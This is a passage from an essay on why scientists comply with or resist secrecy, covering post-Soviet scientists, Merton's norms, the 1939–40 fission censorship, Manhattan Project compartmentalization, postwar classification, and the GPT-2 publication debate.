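The collapse of the Soviet Union weakened one of the constraints that kept scientists from sharing secrets, because the state stopped being a dependable employer. Ball and Gerber report in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. They surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about 21 percent would consider moving to countries such as Iran or North Korea to work. Most felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority favored controls on weapons researchers' freedom to work abroad. For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), Tikhonov surveyed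 five nuclear cities where more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Only 14 percent of the experts there wanted to work outside Russia. At three missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex.

Pay was not all that kept most of these scientists at home, but it did seem to matter. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 12 percent of the scientists with Western grants were willing to move to one of the countries of concern, against 25 percent of those without. The grants may explain the gap, or funders may have favored scientists who were already less inclined to leave. One of Tikhonov's respondents said that "the main thing is that I should be paid money". Neither survey can isolate the effect of consent, because Russia kept its secrecy laws, and people in a guarded city had reason to be careful about what they told an interviewer. The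 atomic energy ministry also refused Ball's team access to its institutes, which employed many of the people whose answers mattered most.

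## The view that science should be open and that researchers are right to resist

Defenders of the consent and structural views try to explain why researchers comply with secrecy, and can leave open whether they should. Many scientists think researchers should not comply. They believe science works only if results circulate, so a government that suppresses findings damages the research it hopes to use, and researchers who resist are defending their profession. This is a moral position, but it also suggests that the cryptographers resisted because they, like other scientists, had learned that secrecy is wrong.

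### Common ownership of findings

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton identified four norms that scientists treat as binding. He inferred them from scientists' habits and writings, and from their indignation when someone broke the rules. Universalism means judging a claim by the same criteria whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means that scientists, whatever their private motives, answer to expert colleagues. Organized skepticism means suspending judgment until the evidence is in. "Communism", as Merton used the word, means common ownership of findings. Every discovery builds on earlier work, so it belongs to the scientific community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition.

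Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had nothing to gain by this, but the novelist Aldous Huxley found such a man "selfish and anti-social". The other norms also depend on publication, because colleagues can't check unpublished work. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts scrutinize each other's results, rather than because scientists are unusually honest.

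Merton knew that scientists could abandon the norms in wartime. After ninety-three German scientists and scholars issued a manifesto in 1914, researchers on both sides disparaged the enemy's science. His example concerned universalism, but patriotism could override the norm of common ownership in the same way. His essay appeared in the year the Army took over the atomic bomb project.

### Why results have to circulate

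Merton treated openness as a moral rule with practical benefits. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, concentrated on the benefits. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work alone, they will fit few of them together. They do far better working in sight of one another, because each piece placed shows the others what to try next. Scientists coordinate in this way through published results, without anyone in charge. Polanyi argued that if scientists were isolated from each other, they would soon run out of worthwhile problems and progress would stop.

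The wartime bomb project succeeded with compartmentalization, which resembles the method Polanyi thought hopeless. One could reply that his argument applies to research whose results nobody can foresee, whereas the bomb's designers knew what they were trying to build and could draw on years of open physics. But secret work also leads to unexpected discoveries. Galison (2004) points out in *Removing Knowledge* that gamma-ray bursts, now a major subject in astrophysics, were first detected by secret American satellites looking for Soviet nuclear tests. Polanyi was in any case arguing mainly against the central planning of science, which British scientists had debated since the 1930s. His argument explains why secrecy may slow a field down, but it does not show that secret research must fail.

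### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted openness for a different reason: to prevent a nuclear arms race. He learned of the bomb project in the autumn of 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. In a memorandum to President Roosevelt in July 1944, he wrote that only an agreement based on real trust could prevent nations from competing in secret to build such weapons. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he called for worldwide access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise, including military ones. Countries that could see each other's preparations would have less reason to fear a surprise. In 1948 he urged the Secretary of State to have the United States be the first to offer mutual openness. He published parts of his memoranda to American leaders in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

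Bohr wrote that continued secrecy had split the world's scientists "into separate camps", but he kept to the rules. He made his case privately for six years and went public only in June 1950, after negotiations at the United Nations had failed. He also took no part in secret projects after the war. His conduct shows that a scientist can believe strongly in openness and still comply with secrecy rules, particularly if he thinks governments have to open up together. A physicist who published bomb designs on his own would have given away information without getting any in return.

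Bohr's proposal was partly tried much later. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov with helping to end the arms race by opening Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defense programs to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Velikhov advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so this openness was a government decision rather than an act of defiance.

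### Trust through public attack

Cryptographers have their own security argument for publishing. No test can show that an ordinary cipher will withstand every possible attack, so users' confidence in it depends on how many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. If the design is secret, only the owner's staff and enemies will try, and enemies who succeed will keep quiet. Galison similarly argues that the X-ray laser and the nuclear-powered airplane, which cost billions of dollars, rested on assumptions that would not have survived open review. But these failures are hand-picked, and governments have wasted money on unclassified projects too.

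Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does little harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or can't use it. It does the most good if defenders didn't already know of the problem and can fix it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since programmers can write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in physical locks often fail to meet them. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

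By this standard, ciphers and bombs should be treated differently. People who learn that a cipher is weak can switch to a stronger one, but nobody can make a city safe from a nuclear weapon. A scientist who cared only about security could therefore publish an attack on a cipher and withhold a bomb design without being inconsistent.

### How a norm becomes resistance

Merton thought that scientists learn their norms from colleagues' example and from the penalties for breaking them, and come to feel the norms as a matter of conscience. In his account, credit is the only thing scientists can own, and professors gain it by publishing. If the government tells a professor to hold back a result, a rival may publish it first, and the professor may lose a grant or a promotion as well as the credit. According to Polanyi, scientists also control one another's careers because they fill university posts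 and referee papers, an authority he described as "established between scientists, not above them". An official who asks a professor to keep quiet is therefore competing with colleagues whose approval the professor needs.

Colleagues can also organize. A professional society that runs journals and conferences can publish a disputed paper and share the expense and risk of a conflict with the government. Universities sometimes help too. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) surveyed the officers who manage patents and licenses at 79 research universities. Seventy-two percent said their university prohibited research that could never be published without the sponsor's consent, but only about half thought academics should refrain from classified research.

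These pressures favor openness only if the colleagues who matter work in the open. Galison describes classified research as a parallel world that may be larger than the public one. He estimated that the classified world was five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries, based on figures such as those for 2001. American officials took 33 million classification actions that year, or about 330 million pages at ten pages each, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages. The estimate measures paper rather than scientific knowledge, since the count includes military plans and intelligence, and more than 99 percent of the 2001 actions covered documents that drew on information already classified. But about four million people held clearances, compared with 500,000 college professors. Scientists in that world could find colleagues, reports to read and a career without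 the open literature.

Weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore learned much of their craft from secret documents and could earn their peers' respect without publishing, whereas academic cryptographers built their reputations on published work. The NSA's own mathematicians worked on similar problems in secret, so the subject alone can't explain the academics' attitude, although people who disliked secrecy may have avoided the agency. But physicists had founded nuclear physics in the open, and those who withheld papers on fission in 1940 had grown up with the norms that Merton described. Galison writes that modern secrecy began in part with their self-censorship. A field's origins may matter more for later recruits, who never knew weapons design as an open subject.

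### Secrets that scientists keep for themselves

If scientists learn that secrecy is wrong, they should rarely choose it. Ian Mitroff's *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) concludes that science has a set of counter-norms opposed to Merton's, one of which favors secrecy. Mitroff thought science needed both sets, because each keeps the other from going too far. He followed 42 prestigious scientists who analyzed lunar rocks for three and a half years, and AIP's *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008) records 271 interviews from just after Apollo 11 through Apollo 16. These scientists were an elite competing over very scarce material, so they may have been more possessive than most.

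Surveys of geneticists found the same mixture on a larger scale. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the hundred American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data or materials behind published work, 47 percent had been refused at least once in three years. But colleagues refused only 10 percent of requests, as Campbell and Bendavid note, so the norm is stronger than the 47 percent figure suggests. If each request had an independent 10 percent chance of refusal, someone who made six requests would have a 47 percent chance of at least one refusal. Still, 28 percent of geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. Only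 12 percent admitted to refusing anyone, and the most common reason they gave was the effort involved.

Many geneticists approve of some secrecy before publication. In American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), 91 percent of the geneticists surveyed agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers. But 51 percent also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, so at least 42 percent agreed with both statements. About 30 percent had withheld unpublished results in the previous three years. Of these, 67 percent called protecting their own ability to publish a very important reason, and 21 percent said the same of agreements with industry sponsors. Newcomers can also learn to withhold from the example of others. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral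 students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences, 23 percent said someone had refused them information or materials behind published research.

So perhaps scientists object less to secrecy than to outsiders imposing it. A 2007 National Academies survey of American life scientists suggested considerable support for letting scientists design and run their own oversight of research that others could misuse to cause harm. Some respondents had already changed their experiments although no government rule required it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*. However, few people answered the survey, and they may not have been typical. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 also fit this explanation.

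But a geneticist who keeps a finding secret until a paper is ready expects credit for it within a few years. Government classification can last for decades, and the discoverer may never get public credit. Cryptographers might therefore have resented permanent secrecy even if a committee of their own colleagues had imposed it. To separate this motive from resentment of outside control, a survey would have to include questions about long-term secrecy controlled by researchers' peers, and these surveys did not.

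The norm of openness may also have little political force by itself. Scientists, historians and activists pressed the Clinton administration to declassify nuclear information in the 1990s. Galison judged that none of them would have made even limited progress if industry had not insisted on access too.

### The debate over publishing AI research

AI researchers had a strong openness norm by the late 2010s. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that charged for access. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generated plausible text, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or reviews. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt. Two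 master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the original was pointless.

Shevlane and Dafoe found that the critics had borrowed many of their arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he argued that the dangers were real and made openness more necessary. He may have changed his mind about the risk, but he recommended publishing both times. Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness probably helps security less in AI than in software, since there is no simple patch for a fake news article.

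The norm of openness was never absolute in AI either. Most laboratories sometimes withheld some of the models, data and code that others would need to repeat their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted an established process for deciding what to withhold, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

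## Whether physicists chose secrecy or had it imposed, 1939 to 1945

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the Second World War, American physicists began screening papers on uranium before journals printed them. No law required them to. Two years later the Army took over the bomb project, and many of the same scientists went to work at guarded sites. They had first chosen secrecy and were now under orders to maintain it, so the two periods need separate explanations.

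### Szilard's appeal in 1939

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction for five years. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard had patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists correctly thought that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

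Szilard now asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would work, and he considered publication basic to scientific morality. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

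The Columbia physicists had discovered the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

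Szilard's friends then wrote to other laboratories with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts but agreed to go along.

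Joliot-Curie refused. According to Weart, he believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington physicists had announced the French result. The team cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and Joliot-Curie then announced that he would publish. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers appeared.

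On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them in Britain decided to warn the government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry or the War Office. Weart credits the French paper with setting off official research programs in both countries.

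### Why voluntary restraint needs near-unanimity

One group can reveal a result that all the others are withholding. Suppose that ten groups have the same result and that each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each of the ten groups has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Raising each group's reliability from 95 to 99 percent therefore cuts the risk of at least one failure from about 40 percent to about 10 percent.

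Joliot-Curie's case casts doubt on the assumption that the groups decided independently. He refused to withhold his results partly because he expected others to publish, and Pegram gave up on withholding partly because Joliot-Curie had refused. Levi would call this contingent consent. When groups watch each other, they tend to withhold or publish together. If all ten always acted alike, the chance that everyone withholds would rise to 95 percent, with a 5 percent chance that everyone publishes.

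Weart found that only the Columbia and Paris teams were doing the crucial neutron experiments in 1939, so the number of groups was not the main problem. If each team had independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, the plan would have had a 90 percent chance of success. It failed because the Paris team thought a bomb was a remote prospect and didn't trust the others to keep quiet. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

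### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactors, and he now tried to persuade colleagues one at a time to do the same. Louis Turner at Princeton had written a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which falsely implied that officials were organizing restrictions. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication, perhaps believing he was following a government policy.

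Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them. Fermi kept the result secret after Pegram asked him to, though he still thought the request absurd. German scientists later measured carbon incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart and Quist both think publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the German program.

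On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, on the production of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, but other physicists did, and some as far away as Britain protested its publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin whom Szilard had helped to persuade, had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit. He usually circulated them to the five other members of his uranium subcommittee, then told the editors whether to publish. The subcommittee passed some papers as harmless and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.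 The parent committee also covered other subjects, and according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year.

Editors and authors had several reasons to agree. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were pursuing the defeated French army at the time. Authors also gave up less than they would have under permanent secrecy, because Breit expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The censors were also fellow physicists, and although one of them, Lyman Briggs, headed a federal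 bureau, the subcommittee could not punish anyone.

Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation", but in Weart's 1975 interview, *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled more friction. He said that some people at the first meeting were skeptical, and that one of them, Lee DuBridge, later admitted he had been wrong. The system scientists ran for themselves also excluded people on suspicion. Breit left Szilard out of his correspondence because of prejudice against him, and someone in a high position objected that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable.

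APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from 1946 about 18 papers that their authors had voluntarily withheld, including two, submitted in early 1941, that reported the discovery of plutonium. The journal's editor, John Tate, asked Richard Tolman, a physicist who had led the Army's committee on declassification, whether it was proper to publish. Tolman replied that such an article was "the property of the author" and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised caution, partly because of the Espionage Act. Many of the papers appeared that April, including the two on plutonium, whose authors had waited five years without being ordered to.

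This is good evidence for the consent view, because the government could not easily have punished these authors for publishing in 1940 and had barely tried to restrain them. But the voluntary system was tested only briefly. Smyth reports that so many physicists soon joined war work that the committee almost stopped receiving papers. Time reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that wasn't secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarizes, judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship.

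### Compartmentalization before and under the Army

Quist shows that civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization, although many scientists later blamed the Army for it. The National Defense Research Committee, which took over uranium work in June 1940, consisted largely of scientific administrators under Vannevar Bush, an engineer. To get the armed services to trust them with military secrets, they swore an oath of allegiance, made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and compartmentalized the work. The committee's secretary later thought that such rigid limits had been unnecessary but had probably made the services more willing to share information.

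Bush also saw employment as a way to control what scientists said, which is close to the structural view. In a letter of February 1942, reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he overrode the Navy's refusal to clear Arthur Compton, a leading fission scientist who had signed some political petitions. Bush argued that it might be safer to bring a doubtful scientist into the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than to leave him outside. If a bomb came to seem imminent, he thought the government should do the same with "practically every physicist in the country" who had relevant knowledge.

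General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Army's project, extended compartmentalization to almost everything. Plant blueprints went out in pieces, and managers split orders for raw materials among suppliers so that nobody could guess what the materials were for. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army wanted to keep Germany from learning of the project and speeding up its own, and to preserve surprise. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient, because they would "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity.

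Many scientists disagreed. Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months because nobody put together facts held in separate compartments. He was a critic of the policy, and his estimate cannot be tested. James Franck, a German-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, conceded in September 1945 that Army officers had needed to be strict, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

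Edward Condon, who had come from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories to help run Los Alamos, resigned on April 26, 1943, after about a month there, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's organization. He told the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Breit had quit an earlier post on the bomb partly for the opposite reason. The Nuclear Museum reports that he was frustrated by the project's security breaches and slow progress. Both men could leave for other war research, so at least the most prominent scientists had somewhere to go if they found the rules intolerable.

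### The bargain at Los Alamos

Groves at first wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to be uniformed military officers. Oppenheimer didn't necessarily mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit did, and Groves backed down. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the scientists could then talk fairly freely inside the laboratory, and in return accepted tight controls on outside contact. Groves complained about a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the whole project. Oppenheimer defended it as good for morale, and the two men compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not technicians.

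Controls outside the laboratory were severe. Two fences surrounded the technical area, and from December 1943 censors read personal mail. For a time, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. Patrols confiscated about 30 documents a week that scientists had left unlocked. Oppenheimer worried that such lapses would give the Army a reason to take over security inside the laboratory, so the scientists' freedom depended on their following the rules. Groves had to make concessions to the scientists because he could not build the bomb without them.

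Most workers elsewhere had no such bargain. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that security officers could not give workers the real reasons for secrecy and had to ask them to accept it largely on faith.

The physicist Richard Feynman thought that people worked better if they knew what their work was for. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, he described young Army recruits who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. Feynman recalled that they then began working nights and inventing better methods, and completed nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Other changes may also have contributed, since Feynman had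 just taken charge of the group and it had started to run several problems at once. His story is about effort rather than secrecy, but it suggests that officials could tell workers the purpose of their work without losing control of the information.

### Dissent that stayed secret

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he asked to leave. By his own later account, security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He showed that much of it was false, but he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so they did not learn that he had resigned on principle. If other people's refusal makes refusal easier, as Levi and DeTray argue, concealing his reason was an effective way to keep objections from spreading.

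Szilard's doubts also grew as Germany neared defeat. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1945 to arrange a meeting for Szilard. Einstein explained in the letter, which PBS reproduces, that secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him about the work. Roosevelt died before the meeting. Szilard saw James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but failed to persuade him.

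In June 1945 Franck, Szilard and five others at the Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land first. Szilard then circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected publicly stated surrender terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people at the laboratory signed the final version in July. The Army classified both documents. When Hiroshima was bombed, the public knew of neither, and the petition had not reached Truman.

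Szilard had also asked Teller to join the petition. According to Wellerstein, Teller replied that he did not feel it was his place to object to how the military used the weapon, but that he felt entitled to press for an end to secrecy about the broad issues. He thought people needed the facts to see that another war would be fatal. Neither man took his case to the newspapers, and Bohr was also arguing for openness only in private. Since all of them knew that disclosure was a crime, we can't tell from their restraint how much they accepted the rule and how much they feared the penalty.

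### Leaks and spies

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* cites figures on security breaches from the project's official history. From September 1943, investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and took corrective action on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one group of cases, Southern clergymen mentioned uranium 235 in their sermons, and investigators traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

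Employees who broke security rules usually received a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. Suspected spies fared worse. At Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed employees who were passing information to the Soviet Union, and the Army drafted them where it could and kept them under observation in harmless assignments. Investigators found no German espionage against the project during the war. They did not identify the Soviet Union's most valuable sources, including the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, until after the war.

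The figures include only what investigators noticed, and more agents would have found more carelessness. The official history attributes the protection of information mainly to patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers and an understanding of why surprise mattered. But the security organization wrote this about its own work, while it was also planting undercover agents in laboratories and assigning leading scientists bodyguards who kept watch on them. Roosevelt evidently thought goodwill mattered too. In 1943 he asked Groves to thank the scientists for their willingness to work under special restrictions, and said he was sure they knew the reasons.

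### Fear of Germany and military authority

Fear of a German bomb probably explains much of the voluntary restraint in 1940. Lawrence changed his mind within months, though he faced no new penalty for publishing. But fear had not been enough in 1939, when the French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was. They still published because they thought a bomb was many years away and expected others to publish. By June 1940 British and French scientists had also stopped publishing, so an American who withheld a paper was less likely to lose credit to a rival abroad. Both the danger and the chance that others would comply had increased, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

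Military authority explains more of what came later, including the mail censorship and the degree of compartmentalization, which Groves imposed over many scientists' objections. It does not explain why so many eminent scientists joined, since Groves could not force them to. They accepted his rules along with the job. By early 1944, most of the project's personnel had come to treat compartmentalization as a fact of life. The experiments on rationalization suggest that some may have stopped objecting to it because they could not change it.

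Germany's surrender in May 1945 is a rough test of whether only fear of a German bomb kept scientists quiet. If it had, some should have begun to talk once Germany was defeated. Yet most stayed at work, and the public did not learn about the bomb before Hiroshima. But the war with Japan and the threat of prosecution continued. Breit also thought that many of the scientists had wanted the project because it let them keep up their research and prepare for postwar careers.

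Monthly counts of violations, adjusted for the number of employees and investigators, could show whether discipline slipped after the surrender. Diaries and private letters from before Hiroshima would be better evidence of motive than memoirs, because the bombing changed the way many scientists saw their work. Historians could also compare people at the same site, under the same surveillance, who did and did not know the project's purpose. If those who knew talked less, that would suggest that understanding the reasons for secrecy helped to maintain it.

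## Why weapons scientists accepted classification after the war

In the autumn of 1945, scientists who had kept the bomb secret through the war began lobbying to stop Congress from making that secrecy permanent. They won some important concessions but lost the main argument, and by the 1950s few American scientists were still testing the limits of nuclear secrecy.

### The May-Johnson bill and the Atomic Energy Act

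The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have let military officers help run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for security violations. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it at first. Younger scientists at the wartime laboratories feared permanent military control of research and went to Washington to tell congressmen and reporters so.

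They founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls the campaign one of American scientists' first major attempts to lobby for a specific political goal. The scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature. They also argued that secrecy would delay another country only slightly and would seriously harm American research.

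Their protests stalled the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and President Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946. The act gave the scientists the civilian commission they wanted, but senators had turned its section on sharing information into one on controlling it after news of Soviet espionage broke early that year.

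The act therefore supported both openness and secrecy. The Los Alamos physicist Manley (1950) explained in *Secret science* that it promised to encourage private research and the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms". It also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until certain conditions were met, and it created a category of information called Restricted Data, with penalties that included death. During the war, officials had assumed that they could control only what government employees produced, but many readers thought the new law applied to private citizens too.

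### The Philadelphia manuscript

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had already set out to show that such control was futile. They had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so they had no secrets to keep. In the fall of 1945 they gave each other seminars on nuclear energy, using prewar papers and Smyth's official account of the bomb project. None was an expert, so working out how the bomb functioned would show that physicists anywhere could do the same. They turned their notes into a book. One chapter gave a simplified description of the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki and used the word "implosion", which was taboo even inside the American program.

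Their publisher's reviewers warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of the book secret. The authors denounced censorship at a press conference, but then sent the department a copy and asked it to confirm that no restriction applied. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the department to say nothing. He reasoned that telling the authors exactly what to cut would confirm what they had got right. General Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be cut.

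William Hutchinson, who ran the Army's declassification office, visited Philadelphia twice in July 1946. He accused the group writing the book of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". William Stephens, who led the group, answered that the rate came from a remark by Bohr in the *New York Times* and that the word was in the dictionary. Hutchinson offered a letter approving the book if they dropped the section, and said the publisher would otherwise get a letter objecting to it. The group gave in. They asked Groves to state in writing that nobody suspected them of anything improper, and he declined.

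The new Atomic Energy Commission inherited the dispute in 1947. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory everyone who had received one of the 30 or 40 copies of the draft. The book appeared in late 1948 and attracted almost no attention. That year, Robert Vought, a graduate student who had worked on it, faced a hearing over his security clearance, and the book was one of the things held against him.

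Wellerstein sees in this story the scientists' "impotence in the face of state power". But officials had a weak legal position in July 1946 because the act had not yet passed, and Wellerstein notes that the authors would probably have faced no sanction if they had simply published. The government could still threaten their publisher and their reputations, and it had the opportunity because the authors had asked for its opinion. Even these nine committed opponents of secrecy accepted that officials should at least see the manuscript.

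### Rules that scientists wrote

Scientists had more influence over what the government released. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an Energy Department history, project scientists were pressing for openness and contractors wanted to release their wartime reports. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, to draft a policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey, reported in about two weeks.

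The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. Close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, it wrote, but would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. It sorted the project's information into three classes, which Manley describes:

| Class | Contents | Examples | When to release |
|---|---|---|---|
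| I | Basic science with little direct bearing on weapons or the production of nuclear materials | Most medical research, elementary reactor theory | At once |
| II | Useful knowledge that also bears directly on production or weapons | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory of production plants | Depending on international events |
| III | Mainly military information of little use to science | Weapon design, stockpiles | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

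A scientist who wanted to publish wartime work submitted it through the head of the laboratory. Reviewers from the laboratories compared it with a secret guide, and a central office then decided whether to release it. They cleared about 500 documents in 1946, but many scientists outside the project considered these trivial. In September 1948 the commission recognized whole areas of research as unclassified from the start. It declassified 1,250 papers in 1949, and 60 percent of them did not have to go through the central office. By June 1950 its stated principle was that basic science should be free except where it related directly to weapons.

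This is close to what Tyler and Levi would prescribe. People who understood the work helped write the rules and judged each paper by them. The rules also gave most physicists the freedom to publish ordinary physics, which they had wanted in 1945. Anyone who objected to secrecy could avoid most of it by staying away from weapons.

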